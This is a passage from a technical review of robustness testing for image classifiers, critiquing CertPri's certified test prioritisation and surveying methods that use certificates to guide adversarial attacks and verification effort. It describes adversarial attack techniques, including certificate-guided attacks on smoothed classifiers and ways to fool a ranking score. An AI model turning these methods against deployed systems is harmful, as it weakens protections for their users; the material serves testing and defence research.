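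One remedy is to fix the centre at its starting value. For an input that starts at p = 0.5, the distance to 0.70 is then finite, but the Lipschitz constant of the moving gap no longer gives a valid bound. Suppose the log-odds change by 2 per unit of distance everywhere. The probability then reaches 0.70 after a move of 0.43. The exact constant of the moving gap is about 0.447, and dividing the starting gap of 0.203 by it gives 0.45, which is more than the true distance. Dividing instead by the constant of the probability itself, 0.5, gives a valid bound of 0.41.

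Fixing the centre doesn't help with confident predictions, because whenever the top probability starts above 0.66, the centre is 1, which the network can never output. On an accurate network, this applies to most inputs.

Even if someone fixed these problems and produced sound bounds on the cost of reaching a fixed, attainable probability, the ranking would still have no guarantee. The theorem doesn't connect movement cost with error, so experiments have to show whether misclassified inputs have lower costs. The theorem also doesn't limit how far an attacker can push an input down the list, because the program computes a new score for an altered image, and that score can be higher than the original's. Certifying the ranking against attack would require a proof that no allowed change can raise a misclassified input's score above some level, and Zheng and colleagues don't give one.

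None of these objections prevents the score from ranking inputs well, since a ranking doesn't need a guarantee.

### The original experiments

Zheng and colleagues tested CertPri on 50 pairs of dataset and network, 44 for classification and six for regression. The data included images, text, speech, radio signals, a citation network and tables of personal or housing data. They compared CertPri with DeepGini, the mutation method PRIMA, two versions of surprise adequacy, and MCP, which groups inputs by the boundary they lie near and selects evenly from the groups.

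The table shows average RAUC, where a perfect ranking scores 1. Zheng and colleagues built the attacked sets by mixing equal numbers of original and altered images.

| Test inputs | DeepGini | PRIMA | CertPri |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classification pairs | 0.729 | 0.767 | 0.904 |
| Images, half altered by standard attacks | 0.779 | 0.851 | 0.944 |
| Images, half altered to mislead ranking methods | 0.536 | 0.567 | 0.883 |
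| Images, with access only to the network's outputs | 0.798 | 0.593 | 0.869 |

CertPri also led over the first 100 ranked inputs, with an average RAUC of 0.821 on the classification pairs, compared with 0.679 for PRIMA and 0.615 for DeepGini. On the regression pairs, where RAUC measures how early the largest errors appear, CertPri averaged 0.860 and PRIMA 0.726.

The 50 pairs are less varied than they appear because four networks, two for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet, account for 32 of the 44 classification pairs. Each network appears in eight pairs, two with the original images (with and without access to the network's internals) and six with attacked sets. More than half of the classification pairs therefore include attacked images, which lowers the overall averages of DeepGini and PRIMA.

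CertPri and PRIMA seem to have performed about equally well on unaltered images. Zheng and colleagues report each method's RAUC under the misleading attacks as a percentage of its RAUC on the original images, using the same four networks. The figures are 101% for CertPri, 65% for PRIMA and 67% for DeepGini. Dividing the averages in the table's third row by these percentages gives an original-image RAUC of roughly 0.88 for both CertPri and PRIMA, and 0.80 for DeepGini. So CertPri's lead over PRIMA in the headline average comes largely from attacked images and from the tests that restrict access to the network, where PRIMA can alter only the inputs.

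DeepGini's 0.80 is low compared with later results. In their 2026 tests of NCIP, Liu and colleagues measured RAUCs of 0.874 to 0.942 for DeepGini on six networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The networks are different, so this doesn't prove that the earlier baseline was flawed. But CertPri's 0.88 on ordinary photographs is not high compared with these results for a simple score.

CertPri had a lower RAUC than a competitor on the speech data (0.854, against 0.881 for PRIMA) and the citation network (0.842, against 0.848 for DeepGini). Zheng and colleagues attributed this to vanishing gradients and increased the sampling distance from 4% to 5% of the largest input value, which raised the scores to 0.913 and 0.882. A tester could not tune the distance this way, because computing RAUC requires labels that the tester does not yet have.

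They also retrained CIFAR-10 networks on the top 1% or 5% of inputs from each ranking. Retraining on CertPri's top inputs raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 to 8.4 percentage points, at least 1.65 times the gain from any other method. For making the networks resist attacks, CertPri's top inputs were about as useful as those of DeepGini, MCP and PRIMA.

CertPri is slower than a confidence score such as DeepGini but much faster than PRIMA. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a 50-layer network, DeepGini took 6.9 seconds, CertPri 29.3 seconds and PRIMA about 1,650 seconds. It is surprising that CertPri took only about four times as long as DeepGini, since it computes 60 gradients per image while DeepGini runs the network once. The times probably include work that is the same for every method, such as loading the images.

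### Attacks aimed at other scores

The largest difference in the results is on the images altered to mislead ranking methods. Zheng and colleagues call these adaptive attacks, meaning that the attacker knows how the ranking works and tries to send misclassified images to the bottom of the list. They used three, one for each family of competing methods:

- Against surprise methods, the attack changes the prediction while keeping the neurons' values close to those for training images.
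- Against confidence scores, it changes the prediction and then continues until the wrong class has a probability of up to 0.99 on CIFAR-10 or 0.90 on ImageNet.
- Against PRIMA, it finds noise that misleads the model PRIMA uses for ranking, then alters the image so that PRIMA extracts similarly noisy features.

The attacks worked against their targets, DeepGini and PRIMA, whose RAUCs averaged 0.536 and 0.567. If every altered image is misclassified, at least half the predictions in each set are wrong, and picking images at random would give a RAUC of at least 0.67, which is better than either method.

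CertPri kept its RAUC of 0.883 under the three attacks, but none of them targeted its score. The reason Zheng and colleagues give is that the formal guarantee "cannot be an objective of adaptive attacks", but this doesn't follow from their theorem. Anyone with access to the network can compute the score for any image, so an attacker can start with a misclassified image, try small changes, and keep those that raise the score. Random sampling makes the score noisy, which slows such a search, but averaging several runs would reduce the noise.

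Given CertPri's formula, this attacker would probably look for an image where the wrong class has a probability of about 0.66, which makes the gap largest, and where the network's output is flat, which makes the estimate of L smallest. Such an image would get a high score and go to the bottom of the list. The attack on confidence scores instead pushes the wrong class to 0.99. This shrinks the gap to 0.01, which tends to move the image up CertPri's list, unless the gradients shrink just as much.

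The experiment therefore shows that CertPri resists attacks designed for three other kinds of score. That has some practical value, because an attacker may not know which method a tester uses. Zheng and colleagues also found that mixing CertPri's score into the other methods' scores made those methods more resistant on ImageNet. But a score based on different information will often survive attacks designed for other scores, with or without a theorem behind it. The paper doesn't test CertPri against an attacker who knows its scoring formula, which is the test that would support the word "certifiable".

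### A later comparison

In 2026, Li and colleagues compared DuFP with 23 methods, including CertPri. CertPri's official program did not work with their text networks, and they report its results only for the three smaller image collections. The table gives APFD as a percentage, and a random order scores about 50.

| Images | CertPri | DeepGini | PRIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, clean | 82.2 | 83.7 | 85.4 |
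| Fashion-MNIST, corrupted | 53.2 | 54.8 | 54.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 48.8 | 51.6 | 59.5 |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 72.7 | 77.2 | 70.0 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 65.6 | 70.1 | 66.4 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 49.0 | 49.6 | 56.4 |
| SVHN, clean | 88.9 | 88.7 | 82.5 |
| SVHN, corrupted | 87.9 | 87.8 | 82.1 |
| SVHN, adversarial | 52.2 | 50.3 | 58.6 |

CertPri did worse than DeepGini in six of the nine cases and led by at most 2 points in the other three. The two were nearly tied on clean and corrupted SVHN. Li and colleagues developed a competing method, but they had no stake in which of these two did better.

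CertPri was also slow. It took 15 minutes and 37 seconds to rank 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, while DeepGini took 0.03 seconds once the network's outputs were available. PRIMA took about three times as long as CertPri, whereas it took 56 times as long in the original experiments. Li and colleagues say CertPri is slow because it applies adversarial perturbations to each input. The published algorithm has no such step and only samples random points, which is another sign that the program may not match it.

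Li and colleagues' results conflict most with the original ones on adversarial images. Both studies mixed equal numbers of natural images and images altered by standard attacks, including the basic iterative method and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Zheng and colleagues reported an average RAUC of 0.944 on such sets. If 55% to 60% of the images in Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 set are misclassified, CertPri's APFD of 49.0% corresponds to a RAUC of about 0.7, no better than a random order. Differences in the networks, the attack settings or the program could explain the discrepancy. Such differences can remove an empirical advantage, but a valid guarantee about the ranking would have held in both studies. PRIMA, which has no claimed guarantee, ranked the adversarial images better than CertPri on all three collections.

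## Using certificates to direct attacks and verification effort

A certified radius is at best indirect evidence that a prediction is wrong, but a certificate or a successful attack can settle whether a prediction can be changed. A tester looking for fragile inputs can use both to decide which inputs to spend computing time on.

### Triage with an attack and a bound

The simplest way to do this is triage:

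1. Run a fast attack on every input, and set aside those whose prediction changes.
2. Compute a quick bound, such as CROWN's, for the rest, and set aside those it certifies.
3. Spend the remaining time on the undecided inputs, using stronger attacks or an exact verifier.

The tester only has to label the inputs whose prediction changed, to separate the fragile ones from the misclassified ones.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A tester has 1,000 inputs and five hours of computing time. The attack takes 0.1 seconds per input and changes 300 predictions. The bound, run on the other 700 inputs, takes 0.5 seconds per input and certifies 450. These two steps take 450 seconds in total and leave 250 inputs undecided. An exact verifier with a limit of 300 seconds per input would solve 100 of them in an average of 30 seconds each and run out of time on the other 150. Running it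 on all 250 would take more than 13 hours.

A verifier such as α,β-CROWN already tries an attack and a quick bound before it splits the problem into cases. But if the tester runs it on one input after another, the hard inputs use up most of the five hours before the verifier reaches many of the easy ones.

| How the tester uses the five hours | Inputs settled, on average |
|---|---|
| All three steps on one input before starting the next | 316 |
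| Attack and bound on the whole pool, then the verifier | 787 |
| The same, but with a first verifier limit of 60 seconds | 833 |

The last row assumes that 80 of the 100 solvable inputs take 15 seconds each and the other 20 take 90 seconds each. Trying all 250 inputs with the short limit takes just over three hours, and the tester uses the remaining time for full-length runs.

### What an undecided input means

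An undecided input may not be close to changing class, because the bound may be too loose, as linear relaxation was for input A in the worked example. A tester who reports undecided inputs as weak predictions may therefore be mistaking the verifier's imprecision for a problem with the network.

The first two steps of triage help show which undecided inputs to try next. The bound is a lower limit on the minimum margin, and the lowest margin that the attack found is an upper limit. If the limits are −0.05 and 2, the input is almost certified, and a slightly tighter bound may be enough. If they are −3 and 0.02, the attack almost succeeded, so a stronger attack is a better choice. An input with limits of −3 and 2 could turn out to be robust or not, and will probably take longest to decide. These are rules of thumb, because a bound can be much looser on one input than on another, even for the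 same network.

For very large networks, the lower limit may be too loose to help. A statistical method such as Li and colleagues' DeepPAC can replace it, but gives a weaker guarantee. The number of samples DeepPAC needs doesn't depend on the size of the network, and Li and colleagues applied it to an ImageNet network with almost 37 million hidden neurons. But the radius it computes can exceed the robust radius, so an input that passes this test can be set aside only provisionally.

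### Dividing time among inputs and within one

The verification competition, VNN-COMP, doesn't measure how well a program divides a shared time budget among instances. Ladner and colleagues explain that the time limits for a benchmark's instances can total at most six hours, but a program can't transfer unused time to another instance and gets no bonus for speed. A program therefore gains nothing by abandoning a hopeless run.

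A tester with a fixed budget has reason to stop some verification runs early, since a small share of inputs can use up hundreds of hours, as in Kaulen's checks. Slow progress is one warning sign. If the lowest bound among the remaining cases rises from −0.70 to −0.69 in a minute, reaching the zero needed for a proof would take more than an hour at that rate. But the rate can change, because fixing one neuron may stabilise many others, so a rule that stops slow runs will also stop some that were about to succeed.

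When verifying a single input, checking the cases in a good order mostly helps if the input is fragile, meaning that it has a counterexample. Suppose branch and bound has 1,000 cases left and each takes 0.1 seconds. If the input is robust, the verifier has to check them all, which takes 100 seconds in any order. If one case contains a counterexample, a random order finds it after about 50 seconds on average, but a good order could find it almost at once.

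Some tools combine this kind of search with fuzzing, which runs a program on many altered inputs and checks each result. One of them, ACT from the University of New South Wales, fuzzes many inputs in parallel and also computes bounds and splits cases. Its search draws on previous methods for finding counterexamples early, including Monte Carlo tree search, which divides its time between promising branches and little-explored ones.

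ACT came tenth of 13 in the 2026 competition, but this is weak evidence of whether the combination works. Its developers entered it in only 14 benchmarks, while α,β-CROWN competed in all of them. The competition also didn't compare ACT with a version that had no fuzzing.

### Certificates that tell an attack where not to look

A certificate can make an attack more efficient by ruling out the region closest to the input. *Et Tu Certifications* uses this idea against classifiers protected by randomised smoothing. The attack has two stages:

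1. From the original input, move in the direction that most reduces the lead of the predicted class, and go just beyond the certified radius. If the prediction hasn't changed, compute a certificate at the new point and repeat, skipping every region that an earlier certificate covers.
2. Once the prediction changes, compute a certificate there too. It guarantees the new, wrong prediction throughout a region, so the attack can move back towards the original by almost the whole radius and still have an adversarial example. Repeat to make the change smaller.

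In the first section's toy example, where the smoothing certificate is exact, an attack with a fixed step of 0.01 needs 13 steps to cross the boundary, while the guided attack crosses it in one.

The main experiments used an 18-layer network on three image collections. Projected gradient descent (PGD) was the strongest of the four ordinary attacks used for comparison. It repeatedly follows the gradient while keeping the change within a set limit. All the attacks targeted the smoothed classifier. In each pair below, the first figure is for the guided attack and the second is for PGD. "Excess" is how far the change exceeded the certified radius.

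| Images and σ | Success rate | Median ℓ2 change | Excess | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.5 | 90% / 91% | 2.02 / 2.17 | 82% / 96% | 0.34 / 2.04 |
| MNIST, 1 | 97% / 99% | 2.23 / 2.62 | 90% / 123% | 1.22 / 2.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 91% / 92% | 0.83 / 0.92 | 56% / 72% | 0.53 / 2.17 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 96% / 99% | 1.26 / 1.46 | 56% / 77% | 0.86 / 2.15 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 63% / 82% | 1.14 / 2.05 | 127% / 211% | 4.49 / 51.46 |
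| ImageNet, 1 | 52% / 91% | 1.43 / 3.42 | 157% / 188% | 5.21 / 50.49 |

On CIFAR-10, the success rates were similar, and the guided attack found changes that were 10% to 14% smaller in less than half the time. The ImageNet comparison is less clear because the medians include only successful attacks. The guided attack failed on many more images, so its median may come from easier images. A tester who wants to find as many fragile ImageNet inputs as possible would do better with PGD, unless time is short.

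The experiments also don't show how much of the gain comes from the certificates. An ordinary attack could shrink its changes by moving back towards the original input in small steps and checking the prediction each time. A fairer baseline would do this with the same number of runs of the network as the certificate-guided attack.

The guided attack also did better than PGD in a smaller test on an MNIST network certified with interval bounds, though that test did not include a full search for the best settings of either attack.

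The same technique also helps real attackers, so *Et Tu Certifications* recommends keeping certificates secret. It recommends keeping the vote shares secret too, because anyone who knows σ can use them to reconstruct the certificates. The guided attack still did better than the others when the attacker had to estimate σ.

### Estimated radii as weights

In image segmentation, a network predicts a class for every pixel, such as "road" or "pedestrian". An attacker who may change the image only slightly has to choose which predictions to target. Qu, Li and Wang (2023), in *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models*, estimate a radius for each pixel's prediction and weight the attack toward pixels with small radii.

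The experiments covered three networks and three collections of photographs. The weighted attack improved on plain PGD by an average of 13.9% across all settings and took 11% longer. On one network, with an ℓ2 change of 1.5, plain PGD reduced the share of correctly classified pixels from 94.4% to 39.7%, and the weighted attack reduced it to 30.9%.

These radii are estimates rather than certificates, because Qu and colleagues average the network's probabilities over only eight noisy copies of the image and omit the confidence bound that a smoothing certificate requires. The radii also describe a smoothed version of the network, while the attack targets the ordinary one. Neither problem matters much, because the attack uses the radii only to rank the pixels.

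A poor estimate can still make the attack worse. Qu and colleagues replaced the smoothing estimate with CLEVER, which samples gradients, and repeated the test on the same network:

| Source of the weights | Pixels still correct after the attack |
|---|---|
| None (plain PGD) | 39.7% |
| Smoothing, 8 copies | 30.9% |
| CLEVER, 10 batches of 32 samples | 35.4% |
| CLEVER, 10 batches of 1 sample | 41.6% |

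With one sample per batch, the weights made the results worse overall. The larger version of CLEVER was also roughly 100 times slower than smoothing, and the smaller version was roughly 10 times slower.

The radius may not add anything to ordinary confidence. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.001 on pixel values from 0 to 1, so the noisy copies are almost identical to the original image. The radius should therefore rank pixels in almost the same order as the probability on the original image does. Weights based directly on that probability might work just as well, and they would need no noisy copies.

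The printed weight formula, 1/(1 + e^(2R − 4)), where R is the radius, also can't explain the result. With σ = 0.001, a pixel with a probability of 0.5 has a radius of 0 and a weight of 0.9820, while one with a probability of 0.9999 has a radius of about 0.0037 and a weight of 0.9819. Weights this similar would hardly change the attack, so the program probably measures the radius on a different scale.

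### Fragile inputs that users will meet

Some fragile inputs matter less than others because a system in use may never receive anything like them. In *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) choose starting points for a search by combining an input's fragility with how likely it is to occur in use. They train a second network to compress each image into a few numbers, then estimate how common each combination of those numbers is. They put this likelihood and a fragility score on the same scale, multiply them, and start from the inputs with the highest products. An input with likelihood 0.9 and fragility 0.4 scores 0.36, so it comes before one with likelihood 0.2 and fragility 0.9, which scores 0.18.

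Measuring fragility usually means searching for failures around each input, which uses up the time the ranking is supposed to save. Huang and colleagues therefore predict fragility from two quantities that take little computation. One is the size of the gradient at the input. The other is the difference between the network's output for that input and the most similar output for any input with another label.

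The gradient and the output difference both correlated with a statistical estimate of local robustness, the share of nearby inputs that the network classifies correctly. On five image datasets, with ten networks for each, the average correlations ranged from 0.60 to 0.75 for the gradient and from 0.56 to 0.79 for the output difference. Even the highest average leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained.

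A certificate could replace these predictors when it takes little computation. A 1-Lipschitz network gives a certified radius with every prediction, so a tester could rank inputs by radius and likelihood without any search. For ordinary networks, the tester would have to check whether a quick bound predicts fragility better than the gradient does.

Huang and colleagues also limit how far the search can change an image, so that its true class stays the same. They measure the smallest distance between any two images with different labels in the dataset and allow changes of less than half that distance. This gives ℓ∞ limits of 0.1 for MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10. The MNIST limit is much stricter than the limits of 0.3 and 0.4 within which Tramèr and colleagues could alter digits so that people read them differently.

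### Searching for steep regions

Testers can also look for places where the network's output changes quickly. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) adapts a software testing method that alternates between running a program on particular inputs and solving equations to find new ones. One of its tests checks a proposed Lipschitz constant c by searching a small region for two inputs whose outputs differ by more than c times the distance between the inputs. If it finds such a pair, c is too small for that region.

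The search keeps one input fixed and moves the other to make the outputs as different as possible, then swaps their roles. Around one MNIST image, Sun and colleagues found a pair with a ratio of 10.38, while the highest ratio among a million random pairs was 3.23. The search also did better than random pairs across 50 MNIST and 50 CIFAR-10 images.

The search gives only a lower limit on the true constant, so it cannot certify anything, but it can expose a false certificate. If a certifier claimed a constant of 5 for the region around that MNIST image, in the same norms, the pair would disprove that claim. The gap between 3.23 and 10.38 also shows how badly random sampling can underestimate steepness, the weakness Goodfellow identified in CLEVER.

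Sun and colleagues' other targets concern which neurons are active. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* considers this focus a weakness of concolic testing in general, because patterns of active neurons describe a network's behaviour only superficially. The share of Sun and colleagues' generated tests that were adversarial varied widely. Under the ℓ∞ norm, 13.93% of the tests designed to activate every neuron were adversarial on MNIST, but only 0.79% were on CIFAR-10.
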